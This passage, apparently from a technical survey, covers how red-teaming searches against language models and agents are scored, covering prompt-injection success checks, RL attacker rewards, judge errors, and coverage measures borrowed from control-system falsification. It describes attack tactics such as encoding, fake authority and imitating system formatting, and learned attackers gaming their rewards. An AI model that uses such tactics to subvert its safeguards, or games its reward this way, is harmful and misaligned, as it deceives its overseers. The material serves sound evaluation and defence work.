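When the target is an agent, a program can inspect the results of its actions. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment, simulates email, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. After the agent finishes, a short program checks whether, for example, an email went to the attacker's address or money left the account. The attack does not count as a success if the agent only says it will act. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that four of the five benchmarks it reviews mainly use such yes-or-no checks. The tester needs access to the environment,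 which is easy to arrange in a simulation, but a real attacker may not have it.

A yes-or-no score doesn't show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, which is why engineers replaced "pass" and "fail" with the robustness value. Suppose an agent ignores one planted instruction completely, but in response to another it writes the email the attacker asked for, then stops to ask the user for permission. Both attempts fail the check, so the score gives no basis for preferring the second. Nasr and colleagues say that a yes-or-no score essentially turns the problem into a random search. If one draft in 1,000 would succeed, a random search with 800 queries has about a 55% chance of finding one that works.

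Nasr and colleagues also found log-probability "not useful" as a score for their search. They instead use written feedback, such as what the target wrote after reading the attack, and a separate critic model turns this feedback into a grade from 1 to 10. The program stores both with each attempt. It then shows some strong past attempts and some random ones to a language model, which writes eight new attempts. The grades help the program choose which attempts to build on, and the written feedback helps the model work out what to change. If the target suspected a message because it claimed to come from an administrator, for instance, the model could not tell that from a grade of 4. The search still usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries.

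Nasr and colleagues still use AgentDojo's check to decide whether an attack succeeded, as do Hofer and colleagues. This limits the damage a bad critic can do. If the critic scores poor attempts too highly, the search wastes queries on them, but they are not counted as successes.

People can judge their progress without a graded score. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which entrants received a yes-or-no verdict but could see from the agent's reasoning and tool calls how close an attempt had come. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, which gave entrants a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked.

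Programmed checks can be wrong when they don't quite match the requirement. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model was not allowed to output emojis, symbols or pictograms, and a program checked for violations. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the Chinese characters triggered the check, although the rule was hardly meant to prevent replies in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues, who describe this case, say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this.

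The check on whether the agent completed the user's task can also be wrong. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill's contents. An agent that correctly ignores the planted text still cannot pay the bill, so it fails the check even though it did nothing wrong.

### A learned attacker's reward

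Training an attacker by reinforcement learning requires being able to update its weights and query the target many times. The reward is usually one of the objectives above or a mixture of them. When Nasr and colleagues trained attackers against two defences, they added the likelihood of a harmful target text to a safety classifier's score.

A yes-or-no reward can guide training only if the attacker sometimes succeeds. In Nasr and colleagues' training, each session allows five attempts and counts the best one, and the algorithm compares 32 sessions on the same problem. If an attacker succeeded in 1% of sessions, about 72% of these groups would contain no successes and give the algorithm nothing to learn from. Browser agents make this harder because an attack may have to steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps before anyone can tell whether it worked. OpenAI therefore lets its attacker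 test a draft in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning and actions before choosing a final version.

A learned attacker will exploit any way to earn its reward without causing a real failure. Nasr and colleagues trained one against StruQ, a defence meant to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in its data. The reward was the likelihood that the model would output a target term, and the attacker could choose both the term and the text around it. The attacker quickly learned to repeat a string many times, which earned a high reward because language models tend to continue repetitions, but revealed nothing about the defence.

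GPT-Red's training uses stricter rewards. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, each environment specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as success. The attacker might control the body of one email, a banner on a web page or part of a local file. Success might mean that the agent deletes a directory or sends a secret key to an outside address.

How success becomes a reward depends on the type of attack:

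- For instructions planted in material that an agent reads, both sides can lose, because the defender must also finish its user's task. An agent that abandons its work at the first suspicious email has defeated the attack but has not done its job.
- For chat messages that try to override a developer's rules, programs check most of the results, such as whether the model revealed a PIN. One side's gain is often the other's loss.
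- For jailbreaks, in which a user tries to obtain content that the model should refuse, a rubric measures how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it.

The jailbreak reward needs two extra filters because a graded score is easier to exploit. An attacker could paste harmful text into its message and ask for a translation, which would produce a harmful-looking reply without giving the user anything new. Wallace and colleagues filter out such attacks and any that do not resemble a plausible conversation.

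Only the final attack earns a reward, but GPT-Red can test drafts first. A test run may return the defender's actions, the probabilities of the defender's tokens and comments from judge models. GPT-Red can use this feedback to improve an attack, but the reward for a planted instruction depends on whether the attack worked.

The objective also changes during training because the defender is learning too, so an attack that once earned reward may earn nothing later. In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist an attack and recovered when the attacker found another approach. Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker, which became better at attacking the defender it had trained on but did worse against others.

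### Adaptive stress testing on text

None of these objectives accounts for how likely an input is to occur. Adaptive stress testing does this for control systems, and *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to language models. An attacker adds text to an ordinary Reddit conversation, and the defender continues from there. The attacker succeeds if Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies harmful content, labels the continuation unsafe. The terms of adaptive stress testing correspond to those of this setup as follows.

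| Adaptive stress testing | ASTPrompter |
|---|---|
| Current state of the system, s_t | The conversation so far |
| Disturbance, x_t | The text that the attacker adds |
| Probability of the disturbance in the real environment | Probability that the defender itself would write the added text |
| Failure, such as a collision | Unsafe text |
| Distance from failure, d | How far Llama Guard's unsafety score, from 0 to 1, is below 1 |

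The original method minimises a cost, while ASTPrompter maximises a reward, so the signs are reversed. Writing U for the unsafety score, the reward is

R = w₁ U(reply) + w₂ U(added text and reply) + γ log p(added text) / length.

The second term covers cases in which the added text and the reply are each harmless alone but unsafe together. The last term is the likelihood term from the original cost, divided by the number of tokens so that additions are not penalized for being long. It equals −γ times the logarithm of the perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

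ASTPrompter only adds up weighted terms, without the large constant α that ranked every failing run above every safe one. If w₁ and w₂ are both 0.5 and γ is 0.25, an attack with unsafety scores of 0.9 and a log perplexity of 6 gets a total of 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6. A harmless addition with unsafety scores of 0.1 and a log perplexity of 2 ranks higher, with 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The choice of γ therefore determines how much harm the search will trade for more ordinary wording.

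Hardy and colleagues give three reasons to prefer likely prompts. Such prompts are more likely to come up when nobody is attacking the model. Filters that block strange-looking text are less able to stop them. They should also make better negative examples in safety training, since models seem to learn better from text with low perplexity.

Using the defender's own probabilities only partly solves the problem of where to get a distribution over inputs. These probabilities measure what the model is likely to write next, so they are a reasonable choice for a model that continues text. They are a weaker guide to what customers will ask an assistant, and they don't describe how an attacker behaves when trying to get past a defence.

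On Llama 3.1 8B, 39.0% of the defender's replies to ASTPrompter were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best alternative, a model fine-tuned on prompts known to elicit toxic text. ASTPrompter's additions had a perplexity of about 39, between text from an untuned model (about 21) and human-written attack prompts (about 72). Likely prompts succeeded more often than unlikely ones, although training for success alone raised perplexity. The defender had no safety tuning, so the 39% is not an estimate for commercial assistants. Llama Guard both supplied the training reward and judged the results, so any of its mistakes that the attacker learned to exploit would count as successes.

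### Searches that exploit a judge's errors

When harmful replies are rare, most of the replies flagged by a fairly accurate detector can be false positives. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, search for inputs that raise a weighted sum of scores for six kinds of failure, using a detector with 89% accuracy. If a detector were 89% accurate on both harmful and harmless replies, and 10 in 1,000 replies were harmful, it would flag about 9 harmful replies and 109 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged replies would be harmful.

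Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2024, when Souly and colleagues released StrongREJECT, a benchmark and judge intended to stop evaluations from counting "empty" jailbreaks, in which a model doesn't refuse but provides nothing of use. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had human labellers rate 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful, taken from four open models under several kinds of attack. The labellers considered only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful, even though they used a fairly broad standard that included partial compliance and instructions that would not work in practice.

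The same audit tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. The judge from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was right about 45% of the time on plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on plain requests to a larger Gemma model. Judges probably do better than this in general, because the test included only replies that StrongREJECT had already scored as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. But a search selects the replies it reports as successes in a similar way, so the test is fair for red-teaming.

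Repeated sampling makes a judge's false alarms a bigger problem. Best-of-N, a simple attack, sends randomly altered versions of a request until a judge flags a reply, and the audit allowed up to 10,000 tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless replies will produce about ten false alarms, and the attack will almost certainly count as a success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the auditors multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful.

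An optimiser can exploit a judge more directly when it optimises for the judge's score. The audit found that when Geisler and colleagues' method attacked Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge ranked harmful replies above harmless ones only 48% of the time. The method still exposes a real fault in the likelihood objective, but JailJudge's poor ranking is a reason for caution about the method's rise from 2% to 50%. More generally, the auditors found that human ratings of harm did not consistently increase as attacks progressed. They suggest that optimisation mainly overcomes a model's refusals and does little to make its replies more harmful.

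Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. The audit found requests on which almost all the judges agreed but were usually wrong. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested juries of language models that compare two answers for safety. The best jury was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than single judges, but an apology in an answer or the order of the answers could still affect its choice.

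Judges also miss real failures. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four open safety judges by changing the style of replies or deliberately editing them. It found that small changes in style could substantially increase the share of unsafe replies that a judge labelled safe. A search guided by such a judge may discard an attack that has already worked.

### Checking successes by hand

The usual remedy is for people to read the reported successes. Nasr and colleagues manually checked that none of their attacks merely exploited the scoring. Manual checks matter most when a model rarely fails, because a single grading error can then account for the entire result. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 with attacks from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The automatic grader marked only one attack as successful, and a person who reviewed it found that the grader was wrong.

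When a search produces too many flagged replies to read, a tester can label a random sample, estimate the judge's precision and correct the success rate, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does. The tester can also collect several flagged replies for each request before counting it as broken. If each flagged reply had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, five would include at least one real failure about 71% of the time, and ten would do so about 92% of the time. The actual rates may be lower because a judge can make the same mistake on every reply to a request.

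These checks remove false alarms but don't recover failures that the judge missed, because nobody reads the replies it rejected. Nasr and colleagues' contest partly solved this by letting entrants appeal the automatic verdict to human judges. An automated attacker can't appeal, so its missed successes are found only if someone also checks a sample of the attacks that seemed to fail. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not label rejected replies because most were plain refusals, and finding the few mistakes among them would have used up the labelling budget.

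## Coverage of a bounded input space

Nobody has falsified SB2, but how reassuring that is depends on how much of its input space the tools have tried. Coverage measures how much a tester has tried. A tester can calculate it for control software because the inputs are numbers with fixed limits. Corso and colleagues describe three kinds of coverage: how well the tests fill the input space, how well they fill the space of states the system can enter, and how low a probability of failure they support.

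### Filling the space of inputs

The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide the input space into a grid and count the cells that contain a test. If there are s input signals with n segments each, and the range of each segment's value is divided into k parts, the grid has k^(s·n) cells, so the number of cells grows exponentially with the length of the signals. In the competition's fixed format, a tester of the five-car model can change the throttle and the brake every five seconds for 100 seconds, so each test consists of 40 values.

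| Length of drive | Numbers to set | Cells with ten divisions each | Cells with two divisions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| 25 s | 10 | 10 billion | 1,024 |
| 50 s | 20 | 10^20 | about 1 million |
| 100 s | 40 | 10^40 | about 1.1 trillion |

A run of 1,500 simulations can reach at most 1,500 of these cells. Even if each pedal's range is divided only into an upper and a lower half, visiting every cell would take about 35,000 years at one simulation per second.

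Since almost every cell stays empty, other measures describe how the tests are spread out. Dispersion is the distance from the most isolated point in the input space X to its nearest test. For a set of tests V and a distance d, it is

max over x in X of [ min over x_i in V of d(x, x_i) ].

Suppose a tester varies only the throttle, holding it constant during each test, and runs tests at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The point farthest from any test is 0.55, midway between 0.2 and 0.9, so the dispersion is 0.35. Tests at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 would lower it to about 0.17.

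Dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions, and a single large gap determines its value. Corso and colleagues therefore also give an average version, computed on n grid points with spacing δ:

C = 1 − (1/δ) Σ min(d_j, δ) / n,

where d_j is the distance from grid point j to the nearest test. With grid points at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the distances to the first set of tests are 0.1, 0.05, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1. The formula caps the 0.3 at 0.25, so the distances add up to 0.65 and the coverage is 1 − 0.65/(5 × 0.25) = 0.48. A finer grid gives a stricter measure but takes longer to compute.

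Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are distributed. For any box J that starts at the lowest corner of the input space, it compares the share of tests inside J with J's share of the volume, and takes the largest difference:

D* = max over J of | (tests in J)/(all tests) − vol(J)/vol(X) |.

Coverage is then 1 − D*. In the throttle example, the worst box runs from 0 to 0.2. It holds two of the three tests but only a fifth of the space, so D* is 0.667 − 0.2 = 0.467 and the coverage is 0.533. The evenly spaced tests have a D* of 1/6 and a coverage of 0.833.

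None of these measures depends on the requirement being tested. The evenly spaced tests do better on both dispersion and star discrepancy, but the known violation of the speed requirement uses full throttle, and the uneven set's test at 0.9 is closer to that than any of the evenly spaced tests.

### Filling the space of states

For long tests, measuring coverage of the system's states can be more practical than measuring coverage of its inputs. A 100-second drive may need 40 input numbers, but road speed, engine speed and gear describe much of what the transmission is doing at any moment. Dreossi, Dang and colleagues point out in *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems* that code coverage, which records how much of a program the tests have executed, doesn't apply to the physical part of such a model.

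Researchers first applied dispersion and star discrepancy to states with a method called the rapidly exploring random tree. The method keeps a tree of visited states. It picks a target state, finds the visited state nearest to it, restarts the simulator there, applies an input for a short time, and adds the resulting state to the tree. This needs a simulator that can restart from any state and report its full state, which many can't do.

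Many combinations of values may also be impossible. No sequence of pedal positions can make the simulated car travel at top speed in first gear with the engine barely turning. If only a tenth of the state space is reachable, a perfect search would still leave nine-tenths of it empty, so a tester waiting for coverage close to 1 would never stop. Testers usually don't know in advance which states are reachable.

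Corso and colleagues describe a stopping rule based on the growth rate, g = ΔC/Δ|V|, the increase in coverage per additional state. If 100 new states raise coverage from 0.30 to 0.34, the growth rate is 0.0004. If the next 100 raise it only to 0.341, the rate falls to 0.00001, and the tester may decide that more states would add little.

But coverage can also stop growing because the search is stuck. One of Dreossi and colleagues' models fails in an operating mode that it enters only when eight inputs are each in a particular tenth of their range at the same moment. A random choice meets that condition about once in 100 million tries, so coverage could level off long before a search entered that mode.

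### What a clean record supports

Tests can also support a claim about the probability of failure. If a system fails in a share p of drives, the chance that 1,500 independent drives all pass is (1 − p)^1500, which is 5% when p is about 0.2% and less when p is higher. After 1,500 drives without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free drives gives a good approximation of this limit.

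This exact binomial bound is much tighter than the one in Corso and colleagues' survey, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. After N samples without a failure, they give

Pr[P_fail ≥ p₀] ≤ 2e^(−2N p₀²).

For p₀ = 0.2%, N must be about 461,000 to bring the right-hand side down to 5%. With only 1,500 samples, the inequality gives a bound of 3.5%. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it has to hold for any failure rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most from one set of samples to the next. The exact calculation uses the fact that there were no failures. The gap widens for rarer failures. A bound of one in a million takes about three million failure-free samples by the exact method and about 1.8 trillion by Hoeffding's.

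Either bound applies only to the distribution that the samples came from. If the tester samples drives in proportion to how people use their pedals (the operating distribution), the bound applies to failures on the road. If the tester samples every pedal setting with equal probability, it applies to the share of the input space that fails. The competition's random sampling gave every setting equal probability. In the fixed format, it made ten runs on the speed requirement without finding a violation. If each run used all 1,500 simulations, the 15,000 drives without a violation show with 95% confidence that less than 0.02% of the input space fails. FReaK found a failure in that space in every run. Real drivers press the pedal to the floor far more often than independent random settings would.

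An optimiser's failure to find a counterexample does not support such a bound. An optimiser chooses each input based on the scores of earlier ones, so its tests are neither independent nor typical of use. Simulated annealing could run 1,500 simulations in one corner of the input space and leave the rest untested. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) notes that falsification tools are fast because they sample selectively, which also makes it hard to draw conclusions when they find nothing.

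### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous inputs and still estimate the real failure rate. The tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution q instead of the operating distribution p, and gives each failure the weight p(x)/q(x):

estimated P_fail = (1/N) Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] · 1{x_i fails}.

Suppose one real drive in 10,000 involves hard acceleration throughout, and a fifth of those drives fail by breaking the speed limit. The tester runs 1,000 simulations and makes half of them hard-acceleration drives, of which 100 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one failure in 50,000 drives. Ordinary sampling would need about 50,000 simulations to find one failure.

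The proposal distribution must give some probability to every input that can both occur and cause a failure. If it leaves out a failing region, the estimate will be too low, and nothing in the results will show it. Thinly sampled regions are also a problem. In the example, the other 500 simulations represent 99.99% of real driving, so a failure among them would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold. Even if none of them fails, the exact upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary driving is about 0.6%, far above the estimate of one in 50,000.

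Large weights like this are a sign that the proposal distribution is poor. Corso and colleagues describe two remedies: limiting the largest weights and combining the estimate with one from ordinary sampling. The ideal proposal would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to how often they occur, and the resulting estimate would have no sampling error. But a tester would need to know the failure probability already to construct it, so practical methods learn an approximation from the failures they find.

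### How Part-X estimates the failing volume

Part-X, one of the two Ψ-TaLiRo versions in the competition, estimates what share of the input space fails. It starts with the whole space as one region and repeats these steps:

1. Run simulations in each undecided region and fit a Gaussian process to the robustness values.
2. Run further simulations where this model predicts that a low value is most likely.
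3. Label the region "satisfying" if even a cautious estimate of its lowest value is above zero, or "violating" if even a cautious estimate of its highest value is below zero.
4. Cut each region that is still undecided in two, along a randomly chosen input.

Part-X continues to sample the labelled regions, especially those where the model's estimated probability of failure is higher, and can withdraw a label. It stops when it has used up its budget or has no region left to divide. It then reports the failing volume as a share of the whole space, which equals the probability of failure only if every input is equally likely. Testers can also apply the method to tests from another tool, without running new ones, to compare how well different tools identify the failing regions.

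Pedrielli and colleagues prove bounds on the volume of the input space that Part-X mislabels. The proofs assume that the robustness value is smooth within each of a set of regions, that the settings of the Gaussian process are known, and that the fitted model passes a statistical check. Someone testing a black-box system can't be sure in advance that the first two assumptions hold, though perhaps they can be sure of the third.

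Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on the F-16 collision-avoidance model, varying three starting angles and requiring the aircraft to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. From a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated that 0.0687% of the input space fails, and random sampling gave 0.0679%. At 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 random simulations found no crash, while Part-X found a crash in 4 of its 50 runs, each with a budget of 5,000 simulations. The lowest altitude it recorded was 0.04 feet below ground. At 2,350 feet, neither method found a crash, and Part-X's interval for the failing volume ran from zero to about five in 100 million, a result they call inconclusive.

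These results are encouraging, but the problem had only three inputs.

### Upper bounds of zero

In 2025 Part-X was the only competition entry to provide probabilistic guarantees. Khandait and colleagues list its lower and upper 95% confidence bounds on the failing volume, but do not analyse them in depth. The table shows some of Part-X's results in the fixed format. For comparison, it also shows in how many of ten runs random sampling and one other tool found a failure, with random sampling's mean number of simulations in brackets. AT52 and CC4 are the competition's labels for two requirements.

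| Requirement | Part-X: runs with a failure | Part-X: bounds on failing volume | Random sampling | Another tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 10 | 0 to 0.056% | 0 | FReaK, 10 |
| Engine below 4750 for 10 s | 10 | 11.6% to 27.7% | 10 (18.8) | FReaK, 10 |
| Second gear lasts 2.5 s (AT52) | 10 | 0 to 0 | 10 (74.1) | FReaK, 10 |
| All gaps between cars above 7.5 | 10 | 0 to 0 | 6 (396.7) | ATheNA, 10 |
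| Fourth and fifth cars regain a gap of 8 (CC4) | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 | FReaK, 10 |
| Fuel mixture within limits, power mode | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 | ForeSee, 10 |

On CC4, Part-X found no failures and reported an upper bound of zero, but FReaK found a failure in all ten runs. The failing volume is probably very small, because random sampling found no failures either. If random sampling used its full budget of 15,000 simulations, that result supports an upper bound of 0.02%, rather than Part-X's zero.

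The result for AT52 is worse, because Part-X found failures in every run and still gave a bound of zero. A single failing input has no volume, so a counterexample doesn't strictly contradict that bound. But random sampling needed a mean of only 74 simulations to find a failure, which implies that about 1.3% of the space fails. If both methods used the same space, the bound is wrong. By the same comparison, the bounds for engine speed look too high, since random sampling implies that about 5% of the space fails.

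The way the bounds are calculated may explain the zeros. In Pedrielli and colleagues' experiments, the interval reflects how much the estimates varied between repeated runs. If the competition entry used the same calculation, ten runs that all estimated zero would give an interval from zero to zero, even if all ten had missed the same failures. The exact binomial bound is never zero after a finite number of tests.

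Part-X also had few simulations for so many inputs. Its competition settings allowed 2,000 simulations and required at least 20 for each undecided region, which is enough for about 100 regions. Halving the range of each of the five-car model's 40 inputs once would produce 1.1 trillion regions. On AT52, the gears create flat stretches in the robustness value with jumps between them, which are probably also hard for a smooth statistical model to fit.

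Part-X had trouble even with the F-16 problem, which has only three inputs. The competition uses different ranges for the starting angles, and with those ranges Part-X found no crash and reported an upper bound of zero, while other tools reported crashes in all ten runs. Khandait and colleagues reprinted the Part-X table in 2026 because nobody had submitted new results.

Even an accurate estimate that only a tiny fraction of the input space causes failures would not show that a system is safe. Part-X estimates that at most 0.056% of the input space breaks the speed requirement, but a driver might deliberately keep the throttle fully open.

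### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

A search can use coverage as part of its objective. In 2015 Dreossi and colleagues built RRT-REX, a tool that grows a tree of states guided by robustness values and a coverage estimate based on star discrepancy. The coverage estimate directs the tree towards targets in less explored parts of the state space. Among the visited states near each target, the tool then gives priority to those with low robustness values. Coverage is meant to help the search leave places where it would get stuck using robustness values alone.

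Dreossi and colleagues compared RRT-REX with S-TaLiRo, the older tool on which Ψ-TaLiRo is based, on twelve requirements for four models. RRT-REX falsified eight, one of them only in some runs, and S-TaLiRo falsified five. Neither falsified any of the three requirements for the model that fails only on certain combinations of eight inputs.

RRT-REX did best on a model with a counter that rises while the input is positive and falls while it is negative. The counter must stay below a limit, so a violation needs many more positive inputs than negative ones. With a limit of 50 and a test lasting 200 seconds, RRT-REX found a violation in about seven minutes, while S-TaLiRo found none in 18 minutes. But S-TaLiRo was faster on two requirements for a diesel engine controller, taking 46 seconds to RRT-REX's 156 on one and 204 to its 416 on the other. Robustness values were enough to guide S-TaLiRo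 to these failures, and RRT-REX's extra exploration added time.

This comparison can't show how much coverage contributed. RRT-REX also builds each input step by step and can respond to what the system has just done, whereas S-TaLiRo fixes the whole input before the simulation starts. Dreossi and colleagues credit much of the success on the counter to using robustness values during the run. A fairer test would compare RRT-REX with and without its coverage term.

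According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a later tool, FalsifyAI, was the first coverage-guided falsification method for hybrid systems with neural-network controllers. Its outer loop keeps a queue of input signals, prioritised by coverage measures that take time into account. The inner loop changes each signal slightly to look for lower robustness values. If a changed signal doesn't lead to a violation but does increase coverage, the tool keeps it as a starting point for later searches.

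The competition's results on CC4 are evidence against treating coverage as a goal in itself. Random sampling spread up to 15,000 tests evenly over the 40 inputs and found no failure. CRLFal visited far fewer grid cells, with at most 100 simulations per run, but used reinforcement learning to find a failure in eight of ten runs in 2026.

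## Coverage when the inputs are language

Dispersion needs a distance between tests, star discrepancy needs limits on each input, and sampling bounds need a distribution of use. Pedal settings provide these, but text does not. Throttle settings of 40 and 45 are close by any reasonable measure. But two sentences that differ only in the word "not" can ask for opposite things, while a sentence and its Finnish translation ask for the same thing with almost no words in common. Text also has no natural maximum length, and imposing one doesn't help much. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, calculate that 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form about 10^250 different texts. There is also no agreed distribution for hostile messages.

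Testers therefore use substitutes. For example, if a search against a chatbot produced 20 successful attacks, a tester might sort them by topic and tactic.

| Topic | Tactic | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Fictional story | 12 |
| Fraud | False claim of authority | 4 |
| Privacy | Fictional story | 2 |
| Privacy | Switch to another language | 1 |
| Malware | False claim of authority | 1 |

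### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Testers compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, and testers use the average distance between attacks to measure diversity.

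Suppose this distance is 0.1 between attacks with the same topic and tactic, 0.3 when only the topic matches, and 0.8 when the topics differ. The average over all 190 pairs in the invented set is 0.40. Now suppose a second search reuses one fictional story for every topic, with seven attacks on fraud, seven on privacy and six on malware. Its average distance is 0.59, so it looks more diverse even though it found only one tactic.

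Real embeddings also capture tactics poorly. Damianakis and Psounis grouped 4,663 attack templates by their embeddings and compared the groups with labels describing how each attack was built. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the agreement was 0.36 with a plain encoder and 0.51 when they instructed the encoder to represent how a text was built rather than the request it contained. Even then, when two templates from different benchmarks used exactly the same techniques, they fell into the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. The embeddings still reflected each benchmark's own wording.

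### Cells in a grid

MAP-Elites, a search algorithm from 2015, divides possible solutions into cells by properties that the tester chooses, and keeps the best solution found for each cell. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to attacks on language models, using ten risk categories and ten attack styles to make 100 cells. Each round has four steps:

1. The program takes an attack from one cell and picks a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current attack is weak.
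2. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell's risk category and then its style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The target model replies to the new attack.
4. A judge model compares this reply with the one that the cell's current attack produced, and the attack with the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the stored attacks on two small Llama models successful, and 98% of those on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. However, the program files each attack under the cell the rewriting model was targeting. Samvelyan and colleagues did not use a classifier to assign the cells because it could be inaccurate, so an attack filed under "role play" may not involve role play.

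In the invented set, three topics and three tactics make nine cells, and the search has filled five of them, or 56%. With the same attacks and the same chatbot, coverage falls to 31% if the tester adds a fourth topic and a fourth tactic to the grid, and rises to 100% if the tester counts only the three original topics.

The share of cells a search fills is also a poor measure of how many failures there are. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of 625 cells, arranged by how indirect a request is and how much authority it claims. With 15,000 queries per model, the search filled 63% of the cells for Llama-3-8B and 72% for GPT-5-Mini. For Llama, 370 of the 394 filled cells held an attack that scored above 0.5 for harm, while for GPT-5-Mini none did. That contrast depends partly on the threshold, because GPT-5-Mini's scores averaged 0.47 and peaked at exactly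 0.50. In its comparison with other methods, the paper also reports impossible figures for GCG, with 45 cells filled (7.2% of the Llama grid) but 173 cells above the threshold.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, separately count the grid cells that the search has visited, those where it found a failure, and those where someone has shown that a repair works. They study models that grade steps of reasoning, but their main proof applies to any such grid. It shows that the share of repaired cells puts no limit on how bad the worst remaining cell can be. In a simulated grid of 576 cells, repairing 96% of them left one with 62% of the original maximum severity.

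Shihab and Afrin show that a limit on the worst case also requires the dispersion of the tested attacks and a guarantee that harm changes gradually with distance. Both need a meaningful distance between attacks, which text lacks.

Later versions of Rainbow Teaming mostly keep the grid. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes two of them: Ferret, which scores candidate attacks to decide which to keep, and Ruby Teaming, which adds a memory of earlier attacks. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels its cells by strategy and encoding, which makes the search space smaller but easier to read.

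### Lists of harms and attacks

A simpler measure is the share of listed categories in which the search has found at least one failure. Wei and colleagues require their search to reach a minimum share. They report that their 47 confirmed failures cover all six categories, including data exfiltration and inappropriate tool use. By this measure, the invented set covers all three of its topics, and its single malware attack counts as much as its 16 fraud attacks.

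The lists usually name harms, so they don't show whether the search tried different ways of causing them. PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis's classification of prompt injections, addresses this by leaving out the attacker's goal, the route by which the text arrives and the method that found it. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the text an attacker could change. They arrive at six classes:

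- the instruction itself, for example by adding emphasis
- its apparent source, for example by imitating the system's own formatting
- how readable it is to filters, for example by encoding it
- the reason given for complying
- the situation or role in which the model is supposed to act
- the form that the reply must take

These classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, and one attack can belong to several classes. PIAtlas isn't meant for ordinary jailbreaks, but the invented attacks can be sorted into its classes. All of them give an instruction, and their tactics rely on the situation, the reason for complying and readability. They cover four of the six classes, since none imitates a trusted source or dictates the form of the reply.

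Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 8,663 attacks from public collections, and its labels closely matched those that one of the researchers gave to a sample of 300. Common benchmarks for agents covered only two to four classes of attack. Of two sets of injection tests, AgentDojo covered four classes and InjecAgent covered two. These counts are generous, because a class counts as covered if 5% of a benchmark's templates use it, which means two of AgentDojo's 36. In the *LLMail-Inject* contest, where entrants attacked a defended email assistant, about 69% of the sampled attacks disguised the text in some way, compared with 5% in the other collections. A defence that does well on a benchmark may therefore have faced few of the tactics that people use when their attacks are blocked.

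Damianakis and Psounis examined 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications and found none that needed a seventh class, which they offer as evidence that six are enough. This support is weaker than it may appear, because 709 of the categories concern other matters, such as the attacker's goal, and the rest describe attacks that were already known. Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic and set out conditions for adding another. They also propose a search that goes through the classes one by one, varying the wording within each, but they have not yet compared it with an unguided search.

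### How often known failures recur

Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from how many they have seen only once. The same reasoning works for failures. The Good–Turing estimate, which came out of wartime codebreaking, takes the chance that the next find will be of a new kind to be f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of finds. In the invented set, two of the five kinds appear once among 20 successes, so the estimate is 10%. A related estimate, Chao1, gives the total number of kinds, including those not yet seen:

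S = S_observed + f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. Here it gives 5 + 4/2 = 7, or two kinds still to find.

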